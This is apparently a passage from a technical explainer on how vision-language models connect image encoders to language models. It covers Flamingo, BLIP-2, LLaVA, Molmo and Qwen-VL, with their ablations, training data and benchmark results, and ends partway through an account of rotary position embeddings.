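After fine-tuning, Flamingo approached or surpassed the specialised systems. Alayrac and colleagues trained the connector further on each task, unfroze the image encoder and raised the image resolution. VQAv2 accuracy rose to a record 82.0, while the COCO score rose to 138.1, below the record.

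Flamingo was weaker at plain classification. Its best ImageNet accuracy was 77.3%, which it reached by averaging results over several prompts, each with 16 examples chosen from a pool of 5,000 for their similarity to the test image. Its own image encoder scored 77.9% when used as a zero-shot classifier, the way CLIP is. Contrastive training directly rewards picking the right text for an image, unlike training to predict words.

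### Which parts of Flamingo mattered

DeepMind retrained Flamingo-3B many times, changing one thing each time, and tested each version on the five design benchmarks with four examples per prompt. The overall score is the average of the five results, each taken as a percentage of the best published result on that benchmark.

| Version of Flamingo-3B | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.7 |
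| New cross-attention block before every fourth layer instead of every layer | 68.8 |
| Ordinary transformer instead of the Perceiver Resampler | 66.7 |
| No tanh gate | 66.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 instead of NFNet-F6 | 64.9 |
| Words attend to all earlier images | 63.5 |
| Language model fine-tuned instead of frozen | 62.7 |
| No captioned images in the training data | 60.9 |
| No interleaved web pages in the training data | 53.4 |

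Removing the web pages lowered scores the most. The COCO CIDEr score fell from 86.5 to 54.1, while VQAv2 accuracy fell only from 55.8 to 52.7. CIDEr gives higher scores to captions worded like the human ones, and examples in the prompt show a model that wording. A model that can no longer use those examples would probably lose the most on captions, but the experiment does not separate this effect from the loss of so much training text.

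Training became unstable without the tanh gate. Fine-tuning Chinchilla on image data alone, instead of freezing it, lowered the score by 8 points, which Alayrac and colleagues attributed to catastrophic forgetting. Mixing Chinchilla's original text data back in recovered most of the lost points, but the score (68.6) was still below that of the frozen version, and training took much more compute. Freezing was the best option DeepMind tried in 2022, but later work found a better one.

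Placing a new block before every fourth layer instead of every layer made training 66% faster but lowered the score by 1.9 points, so the larger models have fewer of them.

### How BLIP-2 trains its Q-Former

BLIP-2's connector, the Q-Former (Querying Transformer), also uses trained queries to collect information from an image. It has 32 of them, with 768 numbers each. Unlike Flamingo's resampler, the Q-Former also processes text while it learns what to collect. Li and colleagues started it from the weights of BERT, a text model Google released in 2018, and added cross-attention to the image features in every other layer.

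The queries and the words share the same self-attention layers, but only the queries have cross-attention to the image, so words can get image information only through the queries. In the first stage of training, the Q-Former learns from image-text pairs with a frozen image encoder and no large language model. It trains on three losses at once, each with a different attention mask between queries and words.

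The contrastive loss resembles CLIP's. The mask stops queries and words from attending to each other, so no information passes between them. The model encodes the text as one vector and the image as 32, one per query. The pair's similarity score is the highest similarity between the text vector and any of the image vectors.

The generation loss trains the Q-Former to generate the caption. Each word can attend to the queries and to earlier words, but the queries cannot attend to the words. For the network to predict "SUV", the queries must already contain the vehicle's type, so the loss trains them to extract whatever the captions mention from the image features.

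The matching loss trains BLIP-2 to classify whether an image and a text belong together. For this loss, queries and words can attend to each other. A small classifier scores each of the 32 outputs, and the final score is their average. Training uses deliberately difficult mismatched texts, which random batches rarely contain, as the SigLIP experiments showed.

In the second stage, one linear layer converts the 32 outputs to the length of the language model's word vectors and places them in front of the text. The language model remains frozen, while the Q-Former and the linear layer are trained so that it predicts the words that follow. BLIP-2 uses two families of language model. OPT, from Meta, continues the text it is given. FlanT5, from Google, has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output, so the 32 vectors and the first half of the caption go into the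 encoder, and the decoder generates the rest. FlanT5 had also already been instruction-tuned on text.

The Q-Former passes on far less than the encoder produces. CLIP's ViT-L/14 outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or about 263,000 numbers per image, while the Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers, or about 25,000. Li and colleagues consider this bottleneck useful because it forces the queries to keep only the information relevant to the text.

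BLIP-2 was trained on 129 million images, most of them from the web. Web captions are often poor, so BLIP-2's predecessor, BLIP, generated ten more for each web image. CLIP then ranked all the captions by similarity to the image, and the two best went into the training set.

Skipping the first stage greatly lowered zero-shot VQA accuracy with both language models. With OPT, accuracy also fell steeply as training went on. Li and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but OPT's own weights were frozen, so the decline must have come from the connector giving it increasingly poor input. They note that without the first stage, the Q-Former learns from the text-generation loss alone, much as Flamingo's resampler does. Flamingo succeeded with that loss, but it had 10 billion trainable parameters and far more data.

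### What BLIP-2 gained and what it could not do

BLIP-2's best zero-shot accuracy on VQAv2 was 65.0%, 8.7 points above Flamingo-80B's 56.3%, with 54 times fewer trained parameters. This lead depended heavily on the language model. OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge as well as the image.

| Model | Language model | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-9B | Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | 51.8 | 44.7 |
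| Flamingo-80B | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 56.3 | 50.6 |
| BLIP-2 | OPT, 6.7 billion | 52.6 | 36.4 |
| BLIP-2 | FlanT5-XL | 63.0 | 40.7 |
| BLIP-2 | FlanT5-XXL, 11 billion | 65.0 | 45.9 |

On VQAv2, BLIP-2 with OPT scored about the same as the Flamingo model with a similarly sized language model, and below Flamingo-80B. It beat Flamingo-80B only with FlanT5. Instruction tuning on text had taught FlanT5 to give short, direct answers, which VQA scoring rewards, so some of its 8.7-point lead probably comes from the language model rather than the Q-Former. Either way, BLIP-2 trains fewer parameters than Flamingo. Flamingo-80B stayed ahead on OK-VQA, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because its much larger language model contains more knowledge.

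For captioning, BLIP-2 fine-tuned the Q-Former and the image encoder on COCO. Its best version scored 145.8, against 138.1 for the fine-tuned Flamingo. After this training on COCO, BLIP-2 also scored 121.6 on NoCaps, a test with many objects that COCO's captions never mention. The best earlier result was 113.2.

BLIP-2 could not learn from examples in its prompt. When Li and colleagues put solved VQA examples before the question, accuracy did not improve. They attribute this to the training data, in which every sample held one image and one text, so training never required the model to relate one pair to another. This is consistent with Flamingo performing worse when trained without web pages. The difference matters to a user with a few labelled examples, because Flamingo-80B scored 67.6 with 32 of them, while BLIP-2 stayed at 65.0.

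Salesforce's next version, *BLIP-3* (Xue, Shu and colleagues, 2024), trained on captioned images and two collections of interleaved web documents. MINT-1T has about a trillion tokens, and OBELICS, an open counterpart to M3W, has 141 million documents and 353 million images. *BLIP-3* also showed that the ability to handle several images can fade. After fine-tuning on questions about single images, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.3 on Mantis-Eval, a multi-image test. Further fine-tuning that included multi-image examples raised the score to 56.2.

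### What a fixed number of visual tokens leaves out

Flamingo's resampler and BLIP-2's Q-Former both reduce an image to a fixed number of vectors, 64 in Flamingo and 32 in BLIP-2, before the language model processes the question. A street photograph gets as many vectors as a scanned tax form, and if those vectors don't preserve the amount in the form's bottom row, the language model cannot recover it.

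*CASA* (Böhle, Royer et al., 2025), a study from the French laboratory Kyutai, measured the loss. The researchers trained the same 2-billion-parameter language model three ways on the same data. One version received every visual token, up to 1,156 per image, and the other two received the output of a Q-Former with 128 or 32 queries. The scores are averages over several benchmarks of each kind.

| Type of task | All tokens | 128 queries | 32 queries |
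|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and charts | 74.2 | 62.7 | 56.0 |
| Text in photographs | 74.5 | 70.8 | 67.0 |
| General questions | 60.6 | 57.8 | 56.9 |

Cutting 1,156 image tokens to 32 lowered scores by 3.7 points on general questions and by 18.2 points on documents and charts. This much compression therefore works fairly well for a street photograph but not for a tax form.

*What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Hugging Face's Idefics2 model, reported less of a penalty. Using 64 queries did as well as 128, with average scores of 71.7 and 71.2. With the image encoder and language model both frozen, using a resampler instead of passing on all 729 vectors raised the average from 51.8 to 60.3. But only one of the four benchmarks behind these averages centres on reading text. Idefics2 can also cut an image into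 four crops and process each one along with the whole picture, which gives 320 tokens instead of 64. This helped most on questions about documents and about text in photographs.

BLIP-3 replaces the Q-Former with a resampler that uses 128 queries for each tile of a large image. When Xue and colleagues swapped the resampler for a simpler method that merges each block of four neighbouring vectors, scores on reading text rose from 70.4 to 72.2 and scores on general questions fell from 63.1 to 61.7. The simpler method kept about 182 tokens per tile, however, so it may read text better because it keeps more tokens, not because of how it merges them.

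Another remedy is to condition the queries on the question. BLIP-2 did this when fine-tuned for VQA, and its successor InstructBLIP did it as standard. Xue and colleagues tried it with their resampler, found no significant difference, and left it out. Conversation adds a further difficulty, because queries conditioned on the first question may drop details needed to answer a later one.

### Which later models kept these connectors

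Most later models place visual tokens in the text sequence, as BLIP-2 does, and many have also dropped the learned queries.

| Design | Models that use it |
|---|---|
| New cross-attention layers inside the language model | OpenFlamingo, Idefics1, Llama 3-V, mPLUG-Owl3 |
| Learned queries, with their output placed in the text sequence | Qwen-VL, Idefics2, MiniCPM-V 2.6, BLIP-3 |
| Visual tokens in the text sequence, without learned queries | LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen2.5-VL |

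OpenFlamingo and Idefics1, both from 2023, were open copies of Flamingo, and Meta chose cross-attention for Llama 3-V in 2024. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) lists more than a dozen models that did not use cross-attention. It also reports a complaint that resamplers ignore the two-dimensional layout of an image because their queries aren't tied to positions in it. MiniCPM-V 2.6 kept 64 queries but added position information to correct for this. InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL avoid the problem by merging neighbouring vectors in groups of four, so each token still represents a definite area of the image. In Qwen2.5-VL, a small two-layer network then processes the merged vectors (*Lost in Embeddings*, 2025). LLaVA converts every patch vector directly, without merging.

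Developers moved away from cross-attention partly because they stopped freezing the language model. The Idefics2 experiments compared both designs with the same language model, image encoder and amount of data. The adapted versions used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices beside them. Scores are averages over four benchmarks, with four examples in each prompt.

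| | Both main parts frozen | Both adapted with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention layers | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| Visual tokens in the text sequence | 60.3 | 69.5 |

Flamingo's extra layers, which had 1.3 billion more trainable parameters than the rival connector in this test, help when the language model is frozen. Once the language model can adapt, they add little, and the simpler design of inserting tokens scores 2.2 points higher. DeepMind reported that unfreezing does harm, but Laurençon and colleagues found that this depends on the method. Training with inserted tokens collapsed when they fully unfroze the language model and worked only with gentler LoRA updates.

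BLIP-3 abandoned most of BLIP-2's approach for similar reasons. Xue and colleagues call the Q-Former intricate and say its three losses hinder larger-scale training. They kept the image encoder frozen but trained the resampler and the language model together, with next-word prediction as the only loss. The first stage of training covered about 100 billion tokens.

Most comparisons make cross-attention look worse than it is, which may overstate the reasons for its decline, because they set older cross-attention models against newer models with better data. When Böhle and colleagues trained both designs in the same way, cross-attention was only about 1.5% behind on average. It still trailed clearly on charts and infographics, scoring 75.9 against 80.0 on the ChartQA test. Part of the gap may arise because every layer of the language model updates inserted visual tokens, while cross-attention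 leaves them as the encoder produced them. Updating them in a cross-attention model raised its average score from 54.7 to 56.0 in a smaller experiment, but used much more memory.

Cross-attention has a clear advantage for live video. A model with inserted tokens has to keep every frame's tokens in memory while it writes, so each new frame slows it down. If words attend only to the latest image, as in Flamingo, the program can discard a frame's tokens when the next one arrives. In a simulation of live captioning, the most efficient cross-attention versions processed more than six times as many frames per second as token insertion and used less than a fifth of the memory.

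Böhle and colleagues also found a partial fix for the rule's main drawback, the loss of earlier images. A few extra tokens after each frame attend to it and then remain in the text sequence as a compressed record. With these tokens and direct access to only the latest frame, their adapted version of Qwen2.5-VL came within 3.9% of the original on video questions.

Learned compression is also still used, because a single high-resolution image can produce thousands of visual tokens. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes compression in the style of the Perceiver Resampler as an important practical strategy for such images.

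## How LLaVA projects image patches into a language model and trains it on instructions

LLaVA (2023), short for Large Language and Vision Assistant, uses a connector that passes every patch vector to the language model, without the learned queries of Flamingo and BLIP-2. Its developers trained the language model too instead of leaving it frozen. Much of their work went into the training data, which pair requests about images with good answers.

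### One matrix as the connector

LLaVA's image encoder is CLIP's ViT-L/14. If Z holds the patch vectors of an image, one column per patch, the connector computes

H = W Z

where W is a trained matrix. Each patch vector has 1,024 entries. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, uses word vectors with 4,096 entries, so W has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, or about 4.2 million numbers. BLIP-2's connector has 188 million. Each column of H is one visual token. The tokens go into the text sequence before or after the user's first question, and the language model then processes them exactly as it processes words.

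The connector multiplies each patch vector separately by the same matrix W, so it cannot combine patches or discard unimportant ones. The encoder's self-attention layers have already mixed information across the image, and the language model's layers can select the information relevant to a question.

LLaVA turns each 14 × 14-pixel patch into one visual token, so a 224 × 224-pixel image gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an improved version from later in 2023, uses 336 × 336-pixel images, which give 24 × 24 = 576 tokens, 18 times as many as BLIP-2's 32.

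In the original LLaVA paper, Liu and colleagues report that the model scored 90.9% on a science test with patch vectors from CLIP's second-to-last layer, and 90.0% with those from the last layer. They suggest that the last layer concentrates on global properties, while the one before it keeps more local detail.

### Instructions written from captions and boxes

The web has plenty of captioned images but few requests about images paired with good answers, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write such pairs. The version they used accepted only text, so they described each COCO photograph to it with human-written captions and a list of objects. Each object came with four numbers giving the left, top, right and bottom edges of its box as fractions of the image's width and height.

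The prompt told GPT-4 to answer as if it were looking at the picture, and to ask only questions with a definite answer. A few hand-written examples in each prompt showed the pattern to follow. GPT-4 produced 158,000 samples of three kinds:

- 58,000 conversations about the objects in an image, their number, their actions and their positions
- 23,000 detailed descriptions
- 77,000 reasoning questions with step-by-step answers, such as what challenges the people in the car park face

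### Two training stages

The first stage trains only W, on 595,000 captioned images from CC3M, a collection of about three million web images. The image encoder and the language model stay frozen. Liu and colleagues chose the images by counting noun phrases in the captions, so that rare subjects were included and common ones didn't dominate. They ignored phrases that occurred fewer than three times and took at most 100 captions for each of the others. Each caption became the answer to a request such as "Summarize the visual content of the image." This stage took four hours on eight graphics processors.

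In the second stage, which took ten hours, the projection matrix W and the whole language model train together on the 158,000 GPT-4 samples, while the image encoder stays frozen. The loss is the usual one for next-word prediction, but it counts only the tokens of the answers and the marker that ends each answer, so the model learns to write answers and to stop, but not to write the user's questions.

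Both training stages improved LLaVA's results. When Liu and colleagues skipped the first and trained directly on the science test, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.8%. On their main test of instruction following, LLaVA scored 85.1 with the second stage and 21.5 without it.

### Scores from a judge that received no images

That main test, LLaVA-Bench (COCO), has 90 questions about 30 photographs. Text-only GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each question from the captions and boxes. GPT-4 then received the question, the text description of the image and both answers, and rated each answer from 1 to 10. LLaVA scored 85.1, meaning its ratings came to 85.1% of those for the reference answers.

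The test is more useful for comparing versions of LLaVA than for measuring how good any of them is. LLaVA scored 73.8 when trained on the conversations alone, and adding the descriptions and reasoning questions raised its score by 11 points. The added data also raised the score on conversational questions, from 76.5 to 83.1. But GPT-4 wrote the training and reference answers and did the marking, so a model could gain points by resembling GPT-4. It also could not check any detail that the text description left out.

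A second set, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), is less circular because people wrote its image descriptions. It has 60 questions about 24 varied images, including memes, paintings and sketches. LLaVA scored 67.3, BLIP-2 38.1 and OpenFlamingo 19.1. Part of this gap exists because neither of the other two models had been trained on instructions about images. When asked to explain a meme, for example, BLIP-2 repeated the text printed on it.

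In one failure, LLaVA answered yes when asked whether an open fridge in a photograph contained strawberry-flavoured yoghurt, though it contained strawberries and yoghurt as separate items. Liu and colleagues suggest that LLaVA sometimes handles an image as a "bag of patches", much as CLIP can match a caption while ignoring its word order. They later reported in the LLaVA-1.5 paper that the original LLaVA tended to answer yes to any yes-or-no question because its training data contained few such questions, which may also explain the error.

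ScienceQA has 21,000 multiple-choice school science questions, some with an image. After training on 12,726 of them, LLaVA reached 90.92% accuracy, just below the best published result of 91.68% and above the human score of 88.40%. Text-only GPT-4 scored 82.69%. When the two models disagreed, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 both answers and had it choose a final one, which raised accuracy to 92.53%, a record at the time.

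The combination improved accuracy even on questions with images, from 88.00% to 88.99%, although GPT-4 could not receive the images. Some of these questions can be answered without the image. When asked whether a rocking chair was made of wood or silk, LLaVA chose silk, and GPT-4 corrected it from general knowledge about chairs.

### What LLaVA-1.5 changed

LLaVA-1.5 replaces the single matrix with two, and applies a simple nonlinear function f between them:

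H = W₂ f(W₁ Z)

It also adds question-answering datasets to the training mixture, along with the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." InstructBLIP's one-word replies came partly from training prompts that did not specify whether the answer should be short or long. With this instruction, the language model can learn to give short answers only when asked.

Liu and colleagues added the changes one at a time. GQA consists of short-answer questions about everyday scenes and is scored in per cent. MME consists of yes-or-no questions and is scored out of 2,000. MM-Vet consists of open questions, and GPT-4 marks the answers out of 100.

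| Version (each row keeps the changes above it) | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | – | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| Add VQAv2 questions | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| Add the answer-format sentence | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |
| Two-layer connector | 47.3 | 1355.2 | 27.8 |
| Add questions on outside knowledge and on text in images | 50.0 | 1377.6 | 29.6 |
| Add questions about image regions | 50.3 | 1426.5 | 30.8 |
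| 336-pixel images | 51.4 | 1450.0 | 30.3 |
| Add GQA's own training questions | 62.0 | 1469.2 | 30.7 |
| Add text-only conversations | 62.0 | 1510.7 | 31.1 |
| 13-billion-parameter language model | 63.3 | 1531.3 | 36.1 |

The VQAv2 questions and the format sentence account for 514 of the 722 points gained on MME. The original LLaVA tended to answer yes, so much of that gain probably came from learning when to answer no. The two-layer connector added only 31 points, while the larger language model produced the biggest gain on open questions. Each change was added on top of the previous ones, so the measured gains may depend on the order.

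The format sentence also works for answer formats that were not in LLaVA-1.5's training data. VizWiz consists of questions that blind and partially sighted people asked about their own photographs, some of which do not contain the answer. When the prompt told LLaVA-1.5 to reply "Unanswerable" in such cases, its accuracy on them rose from 11.1% to 67.8%.

### Why a simple connector kept up with learned queries

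The next table shows four models from 2023, each with a 13-billion-parameter language model except Qwen-VL-Chat, which has 7 billion. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Connector | Captioned images for pretraining | Instruction samples | GQA | VizWiz | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 129 million | none | 41 | 19.6 | 42.5 |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 129 million | 1.2 million | 49.5 | 33.4 | 50.7 |
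| Qwen-VL-Chat | 256 learned queries | 1.4 billion | 50 million | 57.5 | 38.9 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Two-layer projection | 558,000 | 665,000 | 63.3 | 53.6 | 61.3 |

These models also differ in their data, image resolution and prompts, so we can't tell from the table whether a projection is better than learned queries. It does show that a model could reach these scores without learned queries or hundreds of millions of captioned images to train them.

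The most likely reason is that LLaVA-1.5's developers trained its whole language model on instructions, while InstructBLIP's stayed frozen. The Idefics2 experiments fit this explanation, because learned queries clearly beat a plain projection when the language model was frozen.

CLIP's contrastive training also simplified the connector's task, because the projection only had to convert CLIP's features into a form the language model could use. A projection keeps every patch, which matters most on documents and charts, as the Kyutai comparison showed.

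Image patches add computation because the language model has to process 576 extra tokens for every image. Training LLaVA-1.5 still took only about 26 hours on eight processors, roughly twice as long as training LLaVA. The model kept more than 98% of its performance when trained on a random half of the instruction samples, so its developers could have used less data.

Keeping every patch does not help if the input image is too small. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) report in *Molmo and PixMo* that LLaVA-1.5 scored 30.3 on DocVQA, a test of reading scanned documents, while their largest model, Molmo-72B, scored 93.5. Molmo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, cuts a large image into overlapping square crops and encodes each one along with a small copy of the whole image. When the researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter version only the small copy, its average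 score over 11 benchmarks fell from 76.9 to 62.8.

Splitting an image into crops multiplies the number of tokens, so Molmo, like Qwen2.5-VL, merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one vector. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a study by the data-curation company DatologyAI, calls it standard to connect a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model with a light projector. The study's models reduce 729 vectors per crop to 243, then apply a two-layer network like LLaVA-1.5's.

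### Errors that come with machine-written data

GPT-4 could only guess at anything the captions and boxes left out, and its guesses went into the training set as facts. The printed example of the car park photograph contains several. GPT-4's description places a backpack near the vehicle's left rear wheel, but neither the captions nor the boxes mention a wheel. It places one suitcase near the centre of the parking area, although the suitcase's box lies close to the left edge of the photograph. It also counts a backpack and a suitcase on the right-hand side as separate items, but their boxes differ by no more than 0.003 on any edge, so they are almost certainly one bag that the annotators labelled twice.

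A model trained on such text learns to produce confident details of the same kind. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) links LLaVA's hallucinations to the scarcity of good instruction data and describes a later version, LLaVA-RLHF, that beat its baselines by 60% on a test for hallucination.

But errors in the text may not be the main cause of hallucination. In the LLaVA-1.5 experiments, hallucination fell considerably when the researchers raised the resolution to 448 pixels, although the training descriptions were as flawed as before. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can tolerate a few errors, and that text more detailed than the input is the greater danger. If a description mentions a small object that is unrecognisable at 224 pixels, the model can lower its loss only by guessing, so it learns to guess even when the description is correct.

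Another remedy is to show the image to the model that writes the instructions. *To See is to Believe* (2023) argues that text descriptions limit how much fine visual detail the instruction data can teach, and uses GPT-4V to write instructions from the images. This became common practice. ShareGPT4V, for example, is a large set of detailed captions written by GPT-4V. Using GPT-4V improves the data's accuracy but makes open models depend on a closed one. Deitke and colleagues call the resulting models distillations of the closed systems, since they learn to imitate a model whose training outsiders cannot examine.

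### Captions that people speak aloud

Molmo's developers set out to train a strong model without text from any other vision-language model. People dislike typing the long captions this required and might copy them from a chatbot, so the developers asked annotators to describe each image aloud for 60 to 90 seconds and kept the recordings as proof that a person had done the work. A text-only language model turned the transcripts into clean captions. The resulting dataset covers 712,000 images, with captions that average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO.

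To create 162,000 question-answer pairs, annotators wrote questions about images, and a text-only language model drafted each answer from a caption and a transcript of any text in the image. This resembles LLaVA's method, except that a person who could see the image accepted the draft or sent it back with a correction. Annotators also marked objects with 2.3 million sets of points to train the vision-language model to count by pointing to each item in turn.

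Several comparisons test how much the spoken captions contributed, using the same 7-billion-parameter model. The average is over the 11 benchmarks.

| Captions used in pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.9 |
| ShareGPT4V and a GPT-4o counterpart, 158,000 images | 74.9 |
| Spoken captions, 178,000 images | 76.3 |
| Spoken captions, 712,000 images | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o captions of the same 712,000 images | 77.5 |

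The human captions did not outperform GPT-4o's. In a separate comparison, people also preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's captions 55% of the time. The advantage of spoken captions is therefore that they avoid dependence on closed models, with almost no loss in performance. The older sets of machine-written captions did worse, probably because their images were less varied.

Deitke and colleagues also dropped LLaVA's first stage, which trains only the connector. They trained all the parts together from the start, with a higher learning rate for the connector so that it adapted faster. Adding a separate connector stage on web data left the average unchanged at 76.9.

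Answer format remained a problem. Where LLaVA-1.5 used a format sentence, Molmo uses a short tag, such as "vqa2:", before questions from each academic dataset, so that the model adopts the clipped style of those datasets only when the tag is present. A version fine-tuned on academic datasets alone scored 72.5 on the benchmarks, only 4.4 points below the standard model, but people preferred its answers just 17% of the time.

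In 2024, Molmo-72B averaged 81.2 on the 11 benchmarks, compared with 78.5 for GPT-4o and 43.9 for LLaVA-1.5. Its lead came largely from counting. On MMMU, a test of university-level problems with images, it scored 54.1, well behind GPT-4o's 69.1.

### Open data in 2025 and 2026

Molmo's successor handles video and several images at once. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected nine new datasets without using closed vision-language models. However, they gave video captions to a closed language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which drafted an answer to each question about a video. Annotators then accepted or revised the draft. The claim of independence from closed models therefore covers the visual information but not all of the wording.

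When a model trains on such a mixture, one caption of 4,000 tokens can outweigh thousands of one-word answers. Clark and colleagues reduce this imbalance for most tasks by weighting each token of an n-token answer by 4/√n. A one-token answer then has a total weight of 4 and a 100-token answer has a total weight of 40, so the longer answer counts 10 times as much instead of 100 times.

The 8-billion-parameter Molmo2 averaged 81.7 on the same 11 image benchmarks, about level with Qwen3-VL of the same size (81.2) and below GPT-5 (83.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (86.2), which were leading closed models at the end of 2025. Molmo2 beat both closed models on VQAv2, but on MMMU it scored 53.0 against their 81.8 and 85.2. Clark and colleagues suspect the cause is a shortage of training data for reasoning about images. *Vero* (2026) describes two ways to train reasoning. A stronger model can write worked solutions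 to imitate, which makes training depend on a teacher again, or reinforcement learning can reward correct final answers without a teacher.

Other groups have merged existing public datasets. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) converted more than 200 sources into one format and trained the same small model (460 million parameters) on their collection and on three earlier ones.

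| Training data | Images | Samples | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 3.9 million | 35.9 |
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 1.8 million | 38.9 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 7.1 million | 44.6 |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 24.3 million | 49.6 |

Leaked test images inflate some of these scores. Between 2% and 3% of the images in the three earlier collections also appear in common benchmarks, compared with 1% in FineVision. Removing these images lowered the earlier collections' scores by 2.7 to 3.7 points and FineVision's by 1.6, so FineVision's lead grew. Wiedmann and colleagues also had models rate every question and answer, including how far the answer depends on the image. Aggressively discarding low-rated samples gave worse results than keeping a broad mixture.

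More careful data selection can still help a great deal. *20/20 Vision Language Models* kept the architecture and computation fixed but removed duplicates from the training data, rebalanced and filtered it, and added synthetic samples. A 2-billion-parameter model gained an average of 11.7 points across 20 benchmarks. DatologyAI, which ran the study, sells this kind of data work, and its pipeline had targeted the task formats of 11 of the benchmarks. On the other nine, the average gain was 7.2 points.

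Later LLaVA models use much larger datasets. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) uses about 85 million image-text pairs and 22 million instruction samples, roughly 140 times as many of each as the first LLaVA. *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (2025) questions the need for more visual instructions. It trained a model on image captions and text-only instructions instead, using 2.7 million samples in total, compared with 9.5 million for the first LLaVA-OneVision model.

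*DecoupleMix* reported in July 2026 that open models still lagged considerably behind closed ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. It attributes part of the gap to the mixture of training data, which closed developers do not disclose and open projects mostly set by trial and error. Clark and colleagues, for example, chose Molmo2's sampling rates by hand after a series of tests. *DecoupleMix* uses small training runs to search for the best proportions, and found that these proportions carried over to larger models and datasets without further tuning.

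## How the Qwen-VL models handle resolution, position and pointing

Alibaba released four versions of Qwen-VL: Qwen-VL in August 2023, Qwen2-VL in September 2024, Qwen2.5-VL in February 2025 and Qwen3-VL in November 2025. The original, like BLIP-2, gave every image the same number of visual tokens. From Qwen2-VL on, the number grows with the image's size, so the codes that mark each token's position had to work for a grid of any shape. The developers also twice changed the scale of the coordinates that the model writes to point at something.

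### From a fixed square to native resolution

Qwen-VL resizes every image to 448 by 448 pixels and splits it into 14-pixel patches, which gives 1,024 patch vectors. A layer of learned queries compresses these to 256 visual tokens. Bai and colleagues added two-dimensional position codes to the layer's queries and keys to limit the loss of location information during compression.

A scanned page of 1,120 × 1,568 pixels, close to the proportions of A4 paper, shrinks by a factor of 2.5 in width and 3.5 in height when it is resized to fit the square. A letter 21 pixels tall ends up 6 pixels tall, less than half the height of a patch.

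Qwen2-VL keeps the image close to its own size, an approach that Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-VL*, call naive dynamic resolution. The encoder cuts the image into 14-pixel patches, however many that takes. A small network then merges each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring patches into one visual token, so a token covers 28 × 28 pixels:

number of visual tokens = (H × W) / 28²

An image of 224 × 224 pixels takes up 66 positions in the language model's sequence, 64 for the picture and one each for the marker tokens before and after it.

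Qwen3-VL uses 16-pixel patches and merges them the same way, so each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. The table shows how many tokens the scanned page takes in each version, not counting the markers.

| | Qwen-VL | Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size the encoder receives | 448 × 448 | 1,120 × 1,568 | 1,120 × 1,568 |
| Patches | 1,024 | 8,960 | 6,860 |
| Grid of visual tokens | none (learned queries) | 40 × 56 | 35 × 49 |
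| Visual tokens | 256 | 2,240 | 1,715 |

The larger patches reduce the token count by 23% at any image size. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the example of an 896 × 896 image, which takes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL.

Qwen2.5-VL still does some resizing, because both sides of an image must be multiples of 28 pixels. A page 1,000 pixels wide might be resized to 1,008. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes the resulting token count as changing in small steps with input size. If the scanned page were 28 pixels taller, Qwen2.5-VL would add one row of 40 tokens.

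Large images require a lot of computation in the encoder as well as the language model. Full self-attention over the scanned page's 8,960 patches makes about 80 million comparisons in every layer. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model limits attention in 28 of its 32 encoder layers to windows of 8 × 8 patches. The page divides into 140 windows, and each patch attends only to the 64 patches in its own window, which cuts the comparisons in those layers by a factor of 140.

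Four layers, spaced evenly through the encoder, keep full attention so that information can cross the window borders. The Qwen team says the computation for windowed attention grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of its square. That is true of the 28 windowed layers, but for this page the other four still make about 95% of all the comparisons. The total is roughly an eighth of what 32 full-attention layers would need.

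An encoder trained on only one image size may do badly at others, so the Qwen team changed the training too. They trained the Qwen2.5-VL encoder from scratch on images in their original proportions. For Qwen3-VL, they started with SigLIP 2 and continued its training at varying resolutions. When each was paired with the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the retrained encoder scored 66.1 on RealWorldQA, a test about everyday scenes, compared with 58.7 for the original. On InfoVQA, a test about infographics, it scored 67.0 compared with 65.3.

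Qwen2-VL has to process video in less detail than still images. In training, it sampled two frames per second, merged frames in pairs and lowered their resolution to keep each video within 16,384 tokens. A ten-minute video therefore has about 27 tokens for each pair of frames, equivalent to a picture roughly 146 pixels square.

### Rotary position codes for time, height and width

The original vision transformer uses learned position vectors, which tie it to the grid it was trained on. Qwen2-VL's encoder instead uses rotary position embedding, a method already common in language models.

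Rotary embedding changes the queries and keys just before the network compares them. It splits each one into pairs of numbers and treats a pair (a, b) as a point on a plane. For a vector at position p, it rotates the point by the angle pω:

(a, b) → (a cos pω − b sin pω, a sin pω + b cos pω)

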